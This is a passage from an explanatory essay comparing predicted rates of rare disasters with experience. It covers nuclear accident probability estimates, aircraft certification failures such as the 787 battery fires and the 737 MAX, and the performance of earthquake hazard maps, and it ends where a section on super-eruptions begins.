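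*WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) made this kind of defence two years after Three Mile Island. It compared the study with the experience of water-cooled reactors in the United States and worldwide, first without American naval reactors and then with them. It concluded that the true rate could be at most four times the study's central estimate. That limit is 1 in 5,000, which is just inside the study's own error range and is the same rate that the three-accident count gave after Fukushima.

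No single number has replaced the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, because regulators switched to a separate probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for each plant. Rose and Sweeting quote later American and German results from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 2,900 per reactor-year, so the 1975 estimate is well within the range of later ones.

### Estimates from the cost of accidents

Three or four accidents are too few for firm conclusions, as Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018) acknowledge in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*. They therefore analysed 99 nuclear accidents and incidents between 1952 and 2009 that had killed someone or done at least $50,000 of damage. The costs followed a power law in which the chance of a loss of at least S is proportional to 1/S^0.7, so losses at least ten times as large are only about five times rarer. They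 found that losses above $1 billion were about a hundred times more frequent than the 1975 study had predicted.

Some of this gap exists because the two sources cover different costs and facilities. Rasmussen's team counted the cost of evacuation, lost land and decontamination outside the plant, but left out the wrecked reactor and the electricity it would have produced. The later database includes damage to the plant and lost production, which can make up most of the cost when little radioactivity escapes, as at Three Mile Island. It also covers other kinds of nuclear facility. A hundredfold error in the cost curve therefore does not imply a hundredfold error in the core damage frequency, and the accident counts don't support an error anywhere near that large.

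Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, extended the list to 174 events. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million declined after the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl and then levelled off at 2 or 3 a year per 1,000 reactors. The typical cost also fell, but the largest losses grew, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of total losses. From this they estimated an even chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. They warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty", which is fair because the forecast depends on the shape of the cost distribution in a range with only two or three events.

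### Figures for new reactors, and regulators' limits

Companies that sell new reactors publish much lower core damage frequencies than Rasmussen did. Raju quotes about 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year for Areva's EPR and 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear operator gave 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

Raju used Bayes' theorem to test these claims against the world's accidents. He initially treated every possible accident rate as equally likely, then updated those probabilities for n accidents in T reactor-years. For a very low claimed rate r, the probability that the true rate is no higher than r is about (rT)^(n+1)/(n+1)!. With six accidents, this probability is about 3 in a billion billion for the EPR. It rose to about 1 in 100 billion when he assumed that safety improved exponentially as the industry gained experience, by up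 to a factor of 50 over the whole record. He still considered that low enough to rule the claim out.

Raju's calculation shows that the world's past reactors were far less safe than 1 in a million, but the companies were describing new designs. The EPR's figure would make it about 560 times safer than the average reactor in his record. Raju capped the improvement at a factor of 50, so he had largely ruled out the EPR's figure before he looked at the data. A new design with more independent cooling systems and better flood protection may well be many times safer than a 1960s reactor, but how many times safer can't be determined from the old accidents.

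Operating experience can't confirm the companies' figures in any useful time either. By the rule of three, supporting the EPR's figure this way would take about 4 million reactor-years without a core melt, or nearly 10,000 years for a fleet the size of today's.

Raju looks for indirect evidence in how the companies treat liability. Indian law capped compensation for an accident at about 25 billion rupees and let the operator recover some of it from suppliers of faulty equipment. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 10 million per reactor per year, as the suppliers claim, the expected cost of the full amount is 2,500 rupees (roughly $40) a year per reactor, yet foreign suppliers refused contracts on those terms. Raju infers that they don't believe their own numbers. He acknowledges that they may also have feared that a future government would ignore the cap. Their refusal is therefore only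 weak evidence about the accident rate.

Wheatley and colleagues report that specialists in PRA instead reply that the method is sound but most assessments are narrow, often covering only normal operation or only faults that start inside the plant. Sornette and colleagues add that a typical PRA treats each reactor by itself, although an earthquake or flood can strike every reactor on a site. They also write that practitioners have long used the results to find weak points and compare designs, without treating them as the true risk.

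That defence is weaker because regulators also set limits on the numbers. According to Raju, the NRC's goal is a calculated core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and below 1 in a million for accidents that also release a large amount of radioactivity. India's guidelines for new plants set targets of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. A plant can meet such a limit partly because its assessment leaves out earthquakes or neighbouring reactors.

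Whether the world's reactors have, on average, met the American core damage goal depends on how many accidents are counted. If the rate were exactly the goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of three or more accidents in 21,000 reactor-years would be 35%, but the chance of six or more would be only 2%.

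## Aircraft certification: the 787 battery and the 737 MAX

Regulators of large passenger aircraft set a far lower limit than nuclear regulators do. Any system failure that could kill several people must have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight-hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that some proposals for managing AI risks draw on aviation practice.

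### The one-in-a-billion rule

The limit of one in a billion flight-hours goes back to Concorde, according to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) current guidance to manufacturers. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours and that roughly a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They therefore wanted all such faults together to cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic "failure conditions", such as the loss of all flight controls, and divided the limit equally among them.

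The limit thus rests on a rough accident rate, a rough fraction and an assumed count. An aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions could meet the limit for each and still exceed the original total tenfold. The FAA says the values are not accident-rate goals, and has kept them because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. Less severe failures have looser limits:

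| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

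No manufacturer can test for the last of these directly. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion flight-hours without the failure, which would take 5,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day about 160 years. Manufacturers instead use fault trees to combine the failure rates of components, as reactor analysts do.

Suppose a flight computer and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and nobody notices a failed backup until mechanics test it. If they test it every 10 hours, the backup is broken about 1/20,000 of the time, and the aircraft loses both computers about once in 2 billion hours. If they test it every 1,000 hours, the aircraft loses both about once in 20 million hours, which is 50 times the limit of once in a billion hours. The FAA therefore lets manufacturers count scheduled inspections when they calculate the failure rate. The calculation also assumes that the two computers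 fail independently, an assumption that proved wrong for Fukushima's generators.

The FAA doesn't accept probability calculations alone as proof of safety. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and must ensure that no single failure would be catastrophic. A calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen. The FAA also considers it infeasible to quantify pilots' errors, but it lets manufacturers assume that pilots will carry out reasonable tasks correctly.

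### The 787 battery

Boeing's 787 carries two lithium-ion batteries of the same model. One is the main battery and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. Each battery has eight cells, which can "vent" smoke and flammable liquid if they overheat. The FAA had no adequate rules for such batteries on large aircraft, so in 2007 it issued nine special conditions for the 787.

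Boeing classified battery venting with fire as catastrophic and without fire as hazardous. It predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight-hours, which is also the limit for a hazardous failure, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke aboard a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic found flames at the battery. Nine days later, a battery vented on an All Nippon Airways 787 flying in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. By then, the world's 787s had flown less than 52,000 hours in total.

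Two events in 52,000 hours is one per 26,000 hours, which gives a revision factor of about 380. Because there were only two events, the 95% range for the factor runs from about 50 to 1,400. The count also stops just after an event, which biases the factor upwards, and the factor would halve if Boeing meant its prediction to apply to each battery rather than each aircraft. But the prediction was almost certainly wrong. If it had been right for the aircraft as a whole, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

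Boeing had based its prediction on data from the battery's maker, GS Yuasa. None of the company's about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use had failed, and it used a statistical method to estimate a failure rate from that record. The NTSB found the method consistent with normal practice for parts that work under similar stress.

The record may have been long enough to support a rate of 1 in 10 million hours. For a battery of eight cells, that is 1 in 80 million hours for each cell. Supporting that rate by the rule of three takes 240 million cell-hours without a failure, which 14,000 cells would accumulate in about two years of continuous use. The weak point was the comparison between industrial and aircraft cells. The NTSB found no documented analysis of whether the two were used in similar ways and conditions, and only the aircraft cells had to withstand changes in altitude.

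Boeing also had to work out what would happen after a cell failed. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a battery to cause a short circuit. The battery gave off smoke, and the neighbouring cells warmed up but didn't vent. Boeing concluded from this test and the industrial record that an internal short circuit would cause smoke but no fire. Its safety assessment didn't consider that the failure could spread from cell to cell. Boeing identified overcharging as the only possible cause of a fire, so it added protections meant to keep the chance of overcharging below one in a billion.

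GS Yuasa ran the nail test on a pre-production battery, without the electrical grounding it would have in the aircraft, and at the temperature of a typical flight, about 10 to 15 °C, although the battery was approved for use up to 70 °C. When American investigators repeated the test at 70 °C, the failure spread to every cell. Japanese investigators ran three more tests. The failure spread in the two with a grounded battery, at 70 °C and 30 °C, but not in the one with an ungrounded battery, at 30 °C. A few more nail tests under realistic conditions would probably have revealed the problem before the 787 carried passengers.

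The 70 °C limit was unsafe. Boeing had used the same limit as for the nickel-cadmium batteries in its other aircraft, but the NTSB found that the 787's cells began to heat themselves at 62 °C.

The Boston fire was an unmodelled risk because it started in a way that Boeing had ruled out. One fire in 52,000 hours is about 19,000 times the one-in-a-billion limit, but this ratio is a poor measure of the error because it rests on a single event and Boeing had applied the limit only to overcharging. Boeing's reviewers and FAA engineers had checked the safety assessment several times without noticing the gap.

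The FAA grounded the American fleet and in April 2013 approved a redesigned battery inside a steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. In January 2014 a technician at Narita airport saw white smoke from under another Japan Airlines 787, in what the Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) calls a "battery event". The enclosure is meant to protect the aircraft even if the whole battery overheats, so safety depends much less on predicting how often cells fail.

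### The 737 MAX

The error in the 737 MAX's safety assessment had more to do with human behavior than with component failure. Boeing gave the aircraft new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. A faulty sensor could trigger MCAS when the nose was not too high. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people, as FlightGlobal reported.

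Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault with a standard procedure, and to correct it in time. The rules allow a major failure to happen up to 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and their ban on single failures that would be catastrophic doesn't apply to it. Boeing could therefore let MCAS act on a single sensor.

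Boeing already had evidence against the assumption about pilots. In 2012 one of its own test pilots took about 10 seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the aircraft for the US Congress, found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about this. In 2016 Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the aircraft's nose, but its hazard assessment still described the earlier version. Boeing also judged that repeated activations would be no worse than a single one.

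After the crashes, the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined how manufacturers predict pilots' responses. The pilots in both accidents did not react as Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment, and the FAA's guidance gave no clear direction on how to account for several cockpit alerts going off at once.

On 7 November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On 3 December, before the second crash, it completed its own forecast of what would happen if Boeing never fixed MCAS. According to the House committee, the FAA expected that even with the reminder, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over 30 years.

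Spread evenly over those aircraft and years, 15 crashes is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. If each aircraft flies ten hours a day, that is about one in 35 million flight-hours, or nearly 30 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which it expected by July 2019. Only a few hundred aircraft were in service, so the forecast implied roughly a 3% chance of another crash before then, which helps explain the FAA's decision.

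The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed 97 days after the FAA completed the forecast. By then the fleet had reached 387 aircraft, so it had flown for at most about 100 aircraft-years since the forecast. Under the forecast, the chance of a crash in that time was about 1%. Taken literally, one crash in 100 aircraft-years gives a revision factor of about 90. But a single crash is compatible with a factor anywhere from about 2 to 500, and the factor would be smaller if the FAA's forecast allowed for the fleet to grow gradually.

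The most doubtful input was again the assumption about pilots. The FAA assumed that only one in 100 would fail to respond correctly, which the House committee considered far too optimistic given the simulator result. The forecast number of crashes is roughly proportional to this figure. If the FAA had assumed one in ten, it would have forecast about 150 crashes, with around a one in four chance of a crash before July. It is hard to imagine the FAA accepting that risk, so its decision to keep the plane flying depended on a number for which it had little evidence.

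Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, defended the decision at a congressional hearing in December 2019. According to Aerospace America, he said the agency had believed that its emergency order to airlines was enough. This defence is weak because the forecast of 15 crashes already assumed that pilots had received the order.

Congress then commissioned an outside review of the FAA's forecasting method. The FAA declined to discuss the MAX forecast with the reviewers, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) made 13 recommendations and called for better guidance on how officials should account for uncertainty when they act on such forecasts.

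### Engine shutdowns on twin-engine aircraft

Aviation also has a numerical rule that has held up well. American rules normally kept twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport in case one engine failed. In 1985 the FAA began to allow flights up to 120 minutes away, enough to cross the Atlantic, and in 1988 it raised the maximum to 180 minutes. Permission depended on how often the engines had shut down in flight.

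According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), a combination of aircraft and engine needed a rate of about 0.05 shutdowns or fewer per 1,000 engine-hours for 120-minute ETOPS approval. The limit for 180 minutes was 0.02, which the FAA had thought was the best the industry could achieve. By 2007, rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. ETOPS flights had also grown from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004.

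The rate has therefore fallen by at least half. It fell because the hazard changed, not because a bad estimate was corrected. The FAA credits better designs and maintenance, which manufacturers introduced partly to stay within the limits.

Engine shutdowns are measurable because they are fairly common and rarely cause a crash. The FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before it approved an aircraft, enough for about five shutdowns at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours. Five is a small number, but manufacturers keep counting shutdowns across the world fleet after approval and update a rolling 12-month average every month. If the rate rises above the limit, the FAA asks manufacturers how they will lower it, and can order repairs or withdraw the approval.

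Shutdown rates are harder to judge for small fleets. An airline with ten twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown gives it a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above a limit of 0.01. The FAA therefore doesn't withdraw an airline's permission solely because of a high rate. It first looks for a common cause or a fault in the airline's maintenance.

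Estimating crash rates from shutdown rates still requires a model. At 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, one of the two engines shuts down about once in 50,000 flight-hours, and the chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 33,000. Both engines therefore fail roughly once in 1.7 billion flight-hours, which is within the catastrophic limit. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the rate is four times higher and slightly outside the limit. These inputs come from long experience with the same engines in the same kind of service. The 787's battery lacked comparable experience.

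The FAA later relaxed the requirement for experience. Starting with the Boeing 777, manufacturers could win approval for a new aircraft before it entered service if they tested it intensively and showed that they had removed the known faults of earlier designs. This kind of approval relies more on engineering judgment at first, but the shutdown count soon provides a check on that judgment.

The calculation also assumes that the engines fail independently, but a lack of fuel can stop both. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner lost both engines because ground staff had loaded too little fuel, and in 2001 another lost both over the Atlantic because of a fuel leak. Both crews glided to a runway. The FAA's 2007 rule required a low-fuel warning early enough for the crew to reach an airport.

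## Earthquake hazard maps

Because a fault may produce a large earthquake only once in several centuries, engineers who write building codes depend on hazard maps, which estimate how strongly each place could shake and how often. These estimates take much longer to check than engine shutdown rates, which airlines can check within a year or two. Between 2008 and 2011, earthquakes devastated parts of China, Haiti and Japan that hazard maps had shown as fairly safe, and some seismologists wanted to discard the method. Researchers later compared maps from five countries with centuries of historical records and found that the maps appeared to overstate the shaking.

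### How mapmakers calculate the hazard

Most countries use probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which the engineer Allin Cornell introduced in 1968. Mapmakers begin with the sources of earthquakes, meaning known faults and wider zones where unknown faults may exist. For each source they estimate how often it produces earthquakes of each size, usually with the Gutenberg–Richter relation:

log N = a − bM

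N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M, and a reflects how active the area is. The constant b is close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Mapmakers also choose a maximum magnitude for each source and assume that no larger earthquake will happen there.

They then need a ground-motion model, an equation that estimates the typical shaking at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size and how much the shaking varies around that. For each place, they multiply the rate of each possible earthquake by the chance that it would cause shaking above a certain level there, and add up the results.

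Suppose a fault near a town has a magnitude 6 earthquake every 200 years on average, and each one has a 20% chance of shaking the town at more than 30% of the acceleration of gravity. A longer fault farther away has a magnitude 8 earthquake every 1,000 years on average, each with a 50% chance of doing the same. Shaking above that level then has a combined rate of 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0015 per year, or once in about 670 years, and the chance of it in 50 years is about 7%. Repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking gives the town's hazard curve.

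A map can show the level of shaking that has a fixed probability, usually 10% or 2% in 50 years (return periods of 475 and 2,475 years). It can also show the probability of a fixed level of shaking, as maps in Japan often do. The choice of probability can change which regions appear most hazardous. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) compares two USGS maps of the United States. In the 1982 map, the hazard around New Madrid in the Midwest was about a third of that along California's San Andreas fault. In the 1996 map it was higher than California's, largely because USGS had switched from the 10% level to the 2% level.

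Earthquake hazard maps are sensitive to their inputs. For St. Louis, raising the maximum magnitude on the New Madrid faults from 7 to 8 increased the predicted shaking by about 35%, and replacing one published ground-motion model with another increased it by about 80%. There are no instrument records of a large earthquake in that region to show which model is right.

### Wenchuan, Haiti and Tohoku

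The magnitude 7.9 Wenchuan earthquake killed more than 80,000 people in Sichuan, China, in 2008. It happened on the Longmenshan fault, where instruments had recorded few earthquakes. The hazard map had put the shaking expected there on average once every 475 years at less than 16% of the acceleration of gravity, too weak to do much damage to buildings. But the fault lies where the Tibetan plateau is pushing over the lowlands, and satellite positioning showed 1 to 3 millimetres of movement across it each year. At that rate, enough movement accumulates in 500 to 1,000 years for a magnitude 7 earthquake, and longer gaps allow larger ones.

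The magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Haiti in January 2010 struck a fault that a 2001 map had marked as low hazard, again because the mapmakers relied on recent earthquakes. Stein, Geller and Liu think the mapmakers would have estimated a much higher hazard if they had used the fault's longer history and satellite data.

The 2010 edition of Japan's national hazard map gave parts of the northeastern Tohoku coast less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years of shaking at intensity "6-lower" on the Japanese scale, which can damage even well-built structures. This implied a return period of at least 30,000 years. A magnitude 9 earthquake shook the coast that hard on 11 March 2011. The tsunami that followed killed more than 19,000 people and caused the Fukushima accident.

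Robert Geller, of the University of Tokyo, pointed out that every earthquake that killed ten or more people in Japan since 1979 had struck a place where the hazard map showed a relatively low probability. The map showed the greatest danger farther south, along the Nankai Trough, where mapmakers believed large earthquakes were due. He called for Japan to discard both the map and the method. In *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck* (2011), Geller, Seth Stein and Mian Liu added that the map seemed to be doing worse than a map that spread earthquakes evenly over the region, and that nobody had objectively tested such maps.

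### Why the maximum off Tohoku was too low

The Pacific plate slides under Japan along the Japan Trench, off Tohoku. A government committee divided the trench into segments and expected the largest earthquakes on them to have magnitudes between 7 and 8. It estimated a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off one stretch of the coast within 30 years. The committee assumed the segments would not break together, but in 2011 five of them did, releasing about 150 times the energy of the expected earthquake.

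A theory from 1980 had made the low maximum magnitude for Tohoku seem reasonable. Among the trenches then studied, magnitude 9 earthquakes had occurred only where young, buoyant plate was sinking quickly, and seismologists inferred that the two plates gripped each other more tightly there. The plate off Tohoku is old, so the theory implied that a magnitude 9 earthquake was unlikely there. But the pattern was a coincidence in a short record. Magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide, and instruments have been good enough to measure them only since about 1950. If a trench has one every 1,000 years, the chance of finding none in 60 years of records is 94%.

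Evidence against the theory had accumulated for years before 2011. In December 2004 a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the theory put the maximum at about 8. Geologists had found deposits from a huge tsunami that hit the Tohoku coast in 869, and old stone tablets in some villages warned people not to build below them. Satellite measurements showed the plates building up more strain than they would if they mostly slid past each other without earthquakes. According to a conference abstract also titled *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck*, tsunami deposits showed that three large earthquakes had struck the region in 3,000 years, but the mapmakers had not used this evidence.

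Those deposits allow a rough estimate of the error. If each of the three earthquakes shook the coast as hard as the one in 2011, the rate was about 1 in 1,000 per year, and the map's rate was too low by a factor of 30 or more. The factor would be smaller if some of them shook the coast less but still caused large tsunamis.

### Bad maps or bad luck

Arthur Frankel, who led the work on USGS's 1996 map, replied to Stein, Geller and Liu in *Comment on “Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it”* (2013). According to the summary of his defence in *Metrics for Assessing Earthquake-Hazard Map Performance* (Stein, Spencer and Brooks, 2015), the maps allow for improbable earthquakes, some of which happen. Hanks, Beroza and Toda also defended the method in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* (2012), accusing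 the critics of confusing where earthquakes occur with how strongly the ground is likely to shake. Geller's count of deadly earthquakes is open to this objection, since deaths also depend on tsunamis, buildings and how many people live nearby.

Shaking will sometimes exceed the level on a hazard map even if the map is correct. If the world's earthquake zones consisted of 1,000 regions that shook independently, and every map were correct, about two regions a year would exceed their 475-year shaking, and people would hear about those regions. Even 30,000-year shaking would occur in one of the regions about every 30 years.

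Stein, Spencer and Brooks compare earthquake hazard to a lottery. Each ticket has a low chance of winning, but some ticket wins, and the operators don't change the odds afterwards unless they think the odds were wrong. Mapmakers usually do change their hazard estimates after an earthquake. Italy revised its 1999 map after an earthquake in Molise in 2002, and Japan raised the mapped hazard along both the Tohoku coast and the opposite coast after the 2011 earthquake.

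In *Bayes and BOGSAT*, the same three researchers show how much one unexpected earthquake should change an estimated rate. (BOGSAT stands for "bunch of guys sitting around a table", a common way to choose the inputs.) In their example, the best estimate for a fault is one large earthquake every 50 years, but another strikes just a year after the last. Their formula raises the estimated rate by only 6% if the standard deviation of the original estimate was a quarter of the rate, but almost doubles it if the standard deviation was as large as the rate. A large revision after one earthquake therefore suggests that the mapmakers had little confidence in the old rate, although published maps rarely show this uncertainty.

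Revising a map can also make it worse. If a fault ruptures only once in several thousand years, raising its mapped hazard just after a rupture will make the map fit the past better but overstate the danger for the next 50 years.

The Tohoku map was bad, because tsunami deposits and the Sumatra earthquake had contradicted its maximum magnitude before the disaster. The case against the Wenchuan and Haiti maps is similar but weaker, since slow movement across a fault shows that it can produce a large earthquake but not when. Bad luck is also harder to believe as a general explanation because, less than three weeks before Tohoku, an earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, produced much stronger shaking than the local map had predicted for the next 10,000 years.

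### Testing maps against centuries of shaking

Earthquakes chosen because they were disasters can't show whether hazard maps are too low in general. Researchers also need to include places where little happened. In *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, Salditch, Gallahue, Stein and colleagues (2024) gathered comparisons of hazard models with historical shaking for five countries.

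Instruments have recorded shaking only since about 1900, so the comparisons use intensity, a scale based on damage and other effects, which experts can assign from written accounts. For each site, the researchers checked whether the strongest shaking on record exceeded the level on the map. If the map is right, the expected share of sites where it did is the Poisson probability of at least one exceedance during the record. The last column below gives the return period calculated from the observed share using the same formula.

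| Map | Mapped return period (years) | Length of record (years) | Expected share of sites exceeded | Observed share | Implied return period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 475 | 162 | 29% | 6% | 2,400 |
| Japan | 475 | 510 | 66% | 27% | 1,600 |
| Nepal | 475 | 379 | 55% | 7% | 5,000 |
| France | 475 | 507 | 66% | 34% | 1,200 |
| Italy | 2,500 | 1,008 | 33% | 3% | 30,000 |

Taken at face value, the records give revision factors from about 0.4 for France to 0.08 for Italy, so the maps overstated the rate of strong shaking by a factor of about 2.5 to 12. The thousands of sites are much weaker evidence than they seem, because one earthquake shakes many of them together. But all five maps overstated the rate, and the countries made their maps and collected their records separately.

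Researchers had previously explained the gap in different ways. In 2015 Stein, Spencer and Brooks thought that errors in the historical data were the most likely reason for an even larger gap in Italy, where shaking had exceeded the mapped level at 2 of 800 sites in 2,200 years. Salditch, Stein and Gallahue later wrote in a conference abstract, *Do PSHA Maps Overpredict or Are There Shaking Deficits in the Historic Record?*, that the results implied that "seismic hazards are often overestimated", but they left open whether the models or the data were at fault.

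In the 2024 study, researchers reasoned that an error shared by five countries probably had a common cause, so local mistakes about faults or ground motion were unlikely to explain it. They tested several possible causes, mainly on Californian data. Allowing for soft or hard ground at each site widened the gap by up to 10%. The Californian records leave out small earthquakes that the hazard model includes, and correcting for this reduced the gap by 10 to 15%. Agencies usually publish the mean of many alternative models, which a few high results pull upwards, but using the median instead reduced the gap by only about another 10%.

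Most of the gap came from the equations that convert ground acceleration or velocity, which the maps predict, into intensity. These equations work well for the typical shaking in an earthquake but give intensities that are too high for unusually strong shaking, which is the source of most of the hazard at long return periods. One reason may be that damage also depends on how long the shaking lasts and on its frequency, so a brief, sharp jolt with a high peak acceleration can do less damage than the equations predict. Correcting the equations in California reduced the gap by 40 to 70%.

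Stein had helped start the campaign against the maps, and this result changed his mind. In Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?*, he said the team had suspected serious problems with the maps when the project began ten years earlier. "Now it looks like there’s no fundamental problem with them," he said. In a longer version of the article on Phys.org (2024), he added that maps may still be too high in some places and too low in others. Geller, by contrast, had become more critical of the maps. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017) called for scientists to abandon the method because its assumptions contradict what they know about how earthquakes occur.

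Stein's conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The team tested the correction only in California, where it closed only part of the gap. If it closed 40 to 70% of the gap for the 475-year map, the share of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level would rise from 6% to between 15% and 22%, below the expected 29%. The map would then overstate the rate by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.

Hazard models for Italy can be tested against instrument records without any conversion. *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations* compared three models with about 50 years of measurements at 143 stations. All three predicted too many exceedances at the shortest return period but were compatible with the records at longer ones. That agreement is only weak support for the models, because 50 years of records contain few examples of rare shaking. In Japan, the result also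 depends on the comparison. An earlier study by Miyazawa and Mori found that 500 years of recorded intensities agreed with the 475-year map, according to the conference abstract *Testing PSHA Input Data, Source Models and Hazard Estimates* (2018).

### Right on average, wrong at the disaster

Even a perfect map will look too low in the places where disasters happen. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* (2018), Vanneste, Stein and colleagues simulated 10,000 possible shaking histories for an invented region and compared them with a map that used exactly the right inputs. Over 50 years in a region as quiet as northwest Europe, shaking exceeded the map's 500-year level at 10% of sites on average, as it should. But in individual histories the share ranged from almost none to about 90%. Shaking from a single magnitude 6 earthquake exceeded the map's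 level at 12% of sites on average, and those sites would include the worst-hit towns.

The simulations also show that errors in a map can go undetected for decades. In the quiet region, a map could understate the hazard by 93% or overstate it by more than 200%, and 50 years of data would not reveal the error at the usual level of confidence. In a region 100 times more active, similar to California, only errors between about −20% and +30% would go undetected. The researchers think even this range is too narrow, because they left out the largest earthquakes. They agree that the mapmakers chose poor inputs for Tohoku.

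Another problem with real maps is that they rely on short records. Stein, Geller and Liu describe a simulation with 10,000 earthquake histories, each half as long as the average gap between large earthquakes. About 46% of the histories contained no large earthquake, and 52% contained one. A mapmaker who took each record literally would conclude that the area either never has large earthquakes or has them twice as often as it really does. The estimated rate would be badly wrong in every area, even though the average across all areas would be only about 10% too high. Around half of future large earthquakes would strike areas with none on record, and more than half would if faults need time to build up strain again.

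In North Africa, a 1999 map showed a peak of hazard at the site of a 1980 earthquake in Algeria, but the region's next two large earthquakes, in 2003 and 2004, hit places mapped as low hazard. Records from northern China show that no stretch of fault there ruptured twice in a large earthquake in 2,000 years. The 1976 Tangshan earthquake, which killed nearly 240,000 people in that region, occurred on a previously unknown fault.

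The usual test of a map counts the share of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level, so a site just over that level counts the same as one that shook several times harder. Stein, Spencer and Brooks therefore recommend also measuring how far the shaking was from the prediction, with extra weight on places where more people live.

### Revisions of national maps

Official revisions have raised some hazard estimates and lowered others. New Zealand's 2022 model raised the hazard in most of the country, by an average of 50% or more, according to GNS Science's *Aotearoa New Zealand’s earthquake resilience boosted by release of new hazard model* (2022). Local changes ranged from almost nothing to more than double. *National Seismic Hazard Model*, a page from MBIE, the ministry responsible for building rules, attributes the changes since the previous model, from 2010, to better data and modelling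 and to lessons from the Canterbury and Kaikōura earthquakes. It is hard to tell which change mattered most, because the modellers significantly revised every dataset and component, according to Gerstenberger, Bora and colleagues' *The 2022 Aotearoa New Zealand National Seismic Hazard Model* (2023).

These percentages are changes in the strength of shaking at a fixed probability, and converting them to changes in rate requires the slope of the hazard curve. If shaking twice as strong is four times as rare, which is plausible for an active region, the average increase of 50% means that shaking of a given strength is about 2.3 times as frequent as in the old model.

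Australia's 2018 assessment generally lowered the hazard. RMS (2018), a company that models catastrophes for insurers, cautioned that large earthquakes near the country's capital cities were still possible, though less likely than previously estimated. *The 2018 national seismic hazard assessment of Australia* attributes the reduction mainly to newer ground-motion models and to corrected magnitudes for earthquakes in the early decades of instrument records. Because earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude (a b-value close to 1), overstating every magnitude by 0.3 doubles the apparent rate of earthquakes above any given size.

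Australia's building standard kept the design loads from the early 1990s and added a national minimum, even though the new map's hazard estimates were lower. The concern was that buildings designed for the new 500-year shaking might not protect lives in a rarer earthquake.

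## Super-eruptions, small asteroid strikes and solar superflares

Italy and Japan revised their earthquake maps after earthquakes had contradicted them. Scientists raised the estimated rates of volcanic super-eruptions, strikes by asteroids tens of metres wide, and very large solar flares without waiting for a catastrophe. They reread old records or looked at other stars, and concluded that earlier estimates had missed many events. The new rates are from about 3 to nearly 50 times the old ones.

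### Super-eruptions

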